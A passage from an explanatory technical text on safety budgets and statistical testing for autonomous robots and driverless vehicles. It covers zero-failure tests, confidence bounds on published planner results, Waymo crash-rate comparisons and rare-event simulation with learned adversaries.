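The barrier filter had a similar problem in a simulation where the robot could sense only bumps. Vahs and colleagues had to raise δ from 0.01 to 0.1 because otherwise the robot would not have left its starting position. In one run it still got stuck, because the direct way to the goal would have taken many of its particles through the forbidden area, and it stayed safely in place until time ran out. They then made the robot switch to the most informative direction whenever it had learned nothing for more than a second. This freed the robot,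 but they don't prove that it always will.

### Dividing the budget between layers

Suppose the delivery robot has a collision budget of 0.01 for its ten-crossing mission and uses a planner, a barrier filter and a fallback. The designer can divide the budget as follows:

1. Give limits that no run may break, such as battery charge, to a shield. It needs no share of the collision budget, but its consumption figures should include a safety margin.
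2. Assign each remaining hazard to one layer. Here the planner handles people behind walls, and the filter handles errors in the robot's position near the kerb.
3. Set aside the cost of the fallback. If the robot needs it on one mission in 20 and it then has a 0.02 chance of a collision, it uses 0.001.
4. Convert the filter's share into a limit per measurement. A share of 0.002 over 50 measurements near the kerb allows 0.00004 each, which takes about 25,000 particles. Over 1,000 measurements it would take about 500,000, so the filter should rely on this share only where it is needed.
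5. Keep a margin for hazards outside the model, here 0.001, and give the planner the remaining 0.006. That is enough to look before all ten crossings, but the robot can no longer afford to drive straight through one of them.
6. Compare the plan with operating records. If the robot needs its fallback on more than one mission in 20, increase the reserve and reduce the planner's share.

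## Testing whether the system keeps its budget

A plan calculated to meet the limit can still exceed it in use, because the planner may have miscalculated the risk within its own model, the finished robot may not carry out the plan as intended, or the street may differ from the model. The designer therefore needs to calculate the risk in the planner's model, test the complete system in an independent simulator, and test it in the real world.

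### From the planner's model to an independent simulator

At the blind crossing, a robot that looks first has a collision risk of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005. The calculation is harder for a moving vehicle, and Janson and colleagues show that common shortcuts can misstate a path's collision probability by many multiples, even in simple examples. One shortcut treats collisions at successive points as independent, which overstates the risk when a single sideways drift causes contact at several points. Checking only widely spaced points can understate the risk, because it misses contacts between them. Simulating many complete runs avoids both errors.

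The independent simulator should run the robot's actual software, with its real time limits. Suppose the onboard computer is slow, and at one crossing in five the robot drives straight through before the search has finished. Its risk is then 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0014, which is over the limit. The planner's model doesn't include computing time, so the risk calculated from it is still 0.0005.

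A simulator is independent of the planner only where it uses different assumptions. If it uses the planner's 1 percent probability that a person is behind the wall, tests in the simulator could reveal the timing fault but not an error in that probability.

### The zero-failure test

The simplest trial is to make n crossings and accept the robot if it hits nobody. If its true collision rate is p and the crossings are independent, it passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show a rate below 0.001 with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough crossings that a robot exactly at the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

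0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or 2,995 crossings

For small rates, n is close to 3 ÷ p.

The test is hard on good robots. One that always looks first has a true rate of 0.0005, half the limit, but it passes only 22 percent of the time. Even a robot with a rate of 0.0001 fails about one test in four. A longer test that allows some collisions gives a good robot a better chance with the same 95 percent confidence:

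| Collisions allowed | Crossings needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | About 17,000 | 77% |

Nobody would accept a test on a real street that allows ten collisions with people, so the longer versions belong in simulation or on a closed course with dummies.

The tester has to set the length of the test in advance and count every attempt. If the tester repeats the zero-failure test until the robot passes, a robot exactly at the limit has a 51 percent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

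### What published planner tests establish

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a published experiment. If a planner has no failures in 100 runs, its true rate could still be 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or almost 3 percent. The table applies this to ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues, and to the planner with a running budget by Huang and colleagues:

| Test | Limit on failures | Failures observed | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
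|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero, aircraft | 1% | 0 in 100 | 3.0% |
| ConstrainedZero, LightDark | 1% | 1 in 100 | 4.7% |
| ConstrainedZero, carbon storage | 5% | 5 in 100 | 10% |
| Running budget, junction with two vehicles | 0.0001% | 0 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

In every row the upper limit is above the budget. Moss and colleagues report the aircraft result as 0.00 ± 0.00, where the second figure is the standard error. The usual formula for that error gives zero whenever a sample contains no failures, however small the sample. They would have needed 299 runs without a failure to show a rate below 1 percent. Simulated runs take little computation compared with training, so future papers could easily include enough of them. Even then, the result would apply only to the simulated task.

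### Rates per mile and per hour

For a vehicle that drives continuously, it is natural to measure failures per mile or per hour. If failures occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of none in M miles is e^(−λM), which falls to 5 percent when λM is about 3. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one death per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death. Showing that it is below the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take about 30 million hours without one.

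Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) is the standard reference on how many test miles it takes to show that a driverless fleet is safe. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites it for a requirement of hundreds of billions of miles. The requirement varies so much because a small improvement takes far more miles to prove than a fixed limit. Suppose people cause one death per 100 million miles and a driverless fleet causes 20 percent fewer. The fleet would need more than 10 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that difference. A much safer fleet would need far fewer, especially if the tester counts injuries instead of deaths.

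### The record of a driverless fleet

The largest published record now comes from Waymo, whose vehicles covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
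| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The serious-injury rate corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 percent range for the true rate is roughly 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the top of that range is 15 percent of the human rate, so chance cannot explain the difference. But Waymo counts a serious-injury crash only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity, so the count may rise.

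The results for single cities show why a count of zero needs its mileage beside it. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for three of them:

| City | Miles driven | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
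| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo had none of these crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, this is strong evidence that its crash rate is lower than the human rate. The evidence from Atlanta is weaker, because a fleet with the human rate would also have had none there about 15 percent of the time.

Raw counts can also make a system look less safe than it is. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

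### Choosing a fair comparison

Waymo's comparison depends on several choices. Its human benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody publishes how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo adjusts the benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent.

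The comparison with human drivers also depends on the unit. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts one crash each time one of its vehicles is involved, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. If its rate were compared with crashes per mile, a fleet that matched the human average would look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

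Empty vehicles also lower the injury rate, because nobody is inside to be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. Waymo's vehicles in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Driving empty doesn't affect the injury rate for pedestrians. Waymo had seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93.

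Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, a reduction of 96 percent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found the same reduction over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. For rear-end crashes, the reduction is only 48 percent. A good overall rate therefore doesn't show that a vehicle meets its budget for each hazard.

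In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, published an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that automated-vehicle companies must file with NHTSA. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and other unsuitable cases, which left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. At least two of the three had to agree.

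They judged that about 22 percent of the 736 were, or might have been, serious enough to report. Carrier Management (2026) reported that this group included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles over about 50 million miles. That rate is 68 percent below the human rate. Given sampling error alone, the true reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 percent, and the judgements about which crashes to count add more uncertainty. Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

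The study covered no freeways and found no fatal crashes, so it gives little information about either. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the result as holding "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes after that date may partly reflect the higher threshold.

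Both comparisons support the claim that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than people do on the same kinds of road, but they don't establish an absolute limit as low as the EU's figure. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours. Even with no deaths, that would fall short of the 30 million hours the zero-failure test requires.

### Estimating rare failures faster

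Simulation can replace some of this mileage if it produces failures more often than the world does. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that ordinary sampling needs 10¹¹ runs to estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ with an error of 10 percent. They instead use importance sampling with a learned adversary, a program that chooses the disturbances the robot faces, which might include where a pedestrian walks and when a sensor errs. The tester then reweights the runs, as described earlier for planners.

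At the crossing, a perfect adversary would always put a person behind the wall, make the sensor miss them, and make the robot hit them. Every run would end in a collision with a weight of 0.0005, the exact risk. But as with a planner's ideal sampling distribution, the tester can't construct this adversary without already knowing the risk.

Corso and colleagues therefore train the adversary in rounds. At first almost no runs fail, so they count the worst few as failures and adjust the adversary to produce more like them. They then tighten the definition of failure until only real failures count. The adversary can respond to the state at each step, so it can wait until a small disturbance will do the most harm.

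The new method was tested on a controller that balances an upside-down pendulum for 20 time steps against random pushes. In one version of this task, the true failure rate was about 2.5 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs, ordinary sampling produces about 1.3 failures on average, and its estimates had an average error of 99 percent. The best version of the new method had an error of 11 percent. These errors were measured against a reference failure rate estimated from five million ordinary runs. That many runs would contain only about 127 failures, so the reference rate has an error of roughly 9 percent, and the method may be more accurate than the 11 percent figure suggests.

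The pendulum can fall left or right, but in the version where pushes could have any strength, a single adversary usually learned only one direction and so underestimated the failure rate by 51 percent. Two adversaries learned one direction each, which cut the average error to 10 percent. With a real vehicle, nobody knows in advance how many kinds of failure there are. Corso and colleagues also report that their method fails when the adversary has to control many disturbances at once.

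Xu and colleagues' method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, learns the adversary and the risk in each state together, updating both from individual steps instead of waiting for whole runs. If v(s) is the estimated probability of failure from state s, the method multiplies the true probability of a disturbance that leads to s′ by v(s′) ÷ v(s). At the crossing, a person behind the wall raises the risk of looking first from 0.0005 to 0.05. The method would therefore multiply the probability of a person being there by 100, from 0.01 to 1.

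In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.004, the method needed 552 runs on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. In a harder test, a car turned left across another vehicle's path, with a crash rate of 1.7 in a million. The method's estimate stabilized after about 1,000 runs. Xu and colleagues compare this with 1.76 million ordinary runs, but that many would only give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash. An estimate with 10 percent error would take about 59 million ordinary runs.

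The estimate's accuracy is less impressive. Over five repetitions, it was too high by an average of 1.08 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.88 in a million. Both figures are large compared with the true rate of 1.7 in a million, so a single repetition could easily make a dangerous car appear to meet its budget or a safe one appear to exceed it. A tester should repeat the whole procedure, including training the adversary, and report how much the estimates vary.

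Janson and colleagues also use control variates, a simpler technique that can help when the designer understands the system well. It corrects an estimate using a related quantity whose true average is known. For example, if position errors in the simulated runs are larger than their known average, the sample probably contains too many collisions as well, so the tester lowers the estimated collision rate. If the correlation between position errors and collisions is 0.9, the variance of the estimate falls by 81 percent, and about a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

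### Finding a failure or estimating its rate

Many test programs search for failures without estimating how often they occur. At the crossing, a tester could put a person behind the wall, make the sensor miss them, and see a collision within a few tries. This helps find design faults, but it doesn't measure how often collisions would occur in use, which depends partly on how often people stand there.

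An adversary that causes many crashes can even give the worst estimate of the crash rate. In the left-turn test, Xu and colleagues compared their method with an older one, the cross-entropy method. The older method produced crashes more often, but its estimate of the crash rate was close to zero. They suspect that it concentrated on one group of crashes and missed the rest.

A search that finds no failures also sets no upper limit on the failure rate unless the tester knows how thoroughly it covered the possibilities. The two kinds of test work best together because a search can supply hazards for the model and starting points for several adversaries, and weighted sampling can then estimate how much of the budget each hazard uses.

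### When the model is wrong

Suppose the planner's model has a person behind the wall at 1 percent of crossings, but the true rate is 5 percent. Looking first then has a risk of 0.0025, two and a half times the budget, and the robot would hit somebody about once in 400 crossings. No amount of sampling from the model would reveal this, because the samples are drawn using the 1 percent rate.

The operator doesn't have to wait for collisions to discover this, because the robot sees people far more often than it hits them. It should see somebody on 0.9 percent of its looks if the model is right, and on 4.5 percent if people are there five times as often. Over 200 crossings, or two days of work, it would see people about twice in the first case and nine times in the second. An alarm set at six sightings in that period would sound about 1 percent of the time if the model is right, and almost nine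 times in ten if people are there five times as often.

Sightings alone can't reveal every error, though. If a dirty lens makes the sensor miss half the people instead of a tenth, the risk also rises to 0.0025, but sightings fall to 0.5 percent. If the number of people nearly doubles at the same time, sightings return to 0.9 percent while the risk reaches 0.0045. The operator therefore needs a second source of evidence, such as a fixed camera at a few crossings.

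Testing each part of the calculation separately takes fewer trials and needs no collisions with people. Estimating each factor to within about 10 percent takes about 9,900 observed crossings for the presence of people, 900 staged looks for the sensor's miss rate, and 100 runs at a dummy for the chance of impact. Multiplying the three estimates gives the collision risk to within about 17 percent. Measuring the risk directly with the same precision would take about 67,000 crossings and injure about 33 people. Multiplying the estimates is valid only if the factors are independent. If the sensor mostly misses children, and children are also the most likely to step out, multiplying the averages underestimates the risk.

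### Failures that come in groups

The zero-failure test treats crossings as independent, but a fault can affect many crossings in a row. Suppose such a fault appears on one day in 100, and a tenth of the robot's crossings on those days end in a collision, with no collisions on other days. The average rate is exactly 0.001. At 100 crossings a day, the test takes 30 days. The chance that none of them is a bad day is 74 percent (0.99³⁰), so a robot at the limit passes about three times in four instead of one time in 20.

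More crossings on the same days would barely help. The tester needs 299 separate days to reduce the chance of a wrong pass to 5 percent. A fleet of 20 robots in one city could make 2,995 crossings in a day and a half, but all would share the same weather and software. Spreading the test over seasons, places and lighting conditions would help more than adding crossings. The tester should report the number of separate days and sites beside the number of crossings.

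### When the software changes

A test result applies to the version that was tested. If a team updates a single robot every two weeks, no version completes the 30-day test. Pooling the results of several versions gives a longer record, but that record supports the newest version only if the updates haven't made the robot worse.

A bad update can go unnoticed even when a fleet has a very long record. Waymo's 271.3 million miles include about three crashes with serious injuries. If a new version had ten times that rate, it would cause about 1.1 such crashes on average in 10 million miles, with a 33 percent chance of causing none. Waymo relies on a safety case for the new version before each release and uses its fleet record as a check afterwards.

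The team can compare two versions of the system more efficiently by running both through the same simulated scenes, with the same people and sensor errors. The comparison then depends only on the scenes where one version fails and the other succeeds. The set should include every failure found so far as well as new scenes, because a team that tests only on old failures may fix only those.

### Learning from near misses

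Near misses happen more often than collisions, so they can give an earlier warning. Suppose the robot passes within half a metre of a person ten times for every time it hits one. A collision rate of 0.0005 per crossing then corresponds to a close-pass rate of 0.005, which the operator can measure with about a tenth as many crossings.

That inference holds only if the ratio stays at ten to one. An update might make the robot steer wider around everyone it detects, which would greatly reduce close passes. But if most collisions involve people it doesn't detect, the collision rate would hardly change. The operator would have to count close passes by cause and estimate the ratio for each cause from actual collisions or realistic trials with dummies.

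The record of near misses must also be complete. A robot that fails to detect a person won't log how closely it passed them, so its own log omits the most important cases. Reports from the public or a separate camera could fill part of the gap, provided that the chance of recording a near miss stays constant over time. Otherwise, a fall in reports may only mean that people have stopped reporting.

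Waymo's figures show how much such ratios can differ between drivers. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or a death. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but the company counted three. For a vehicle that avoids minor bumps well but handles high-speed conflicts badly, the human ratio would instead underestimate the number of serious crashes.
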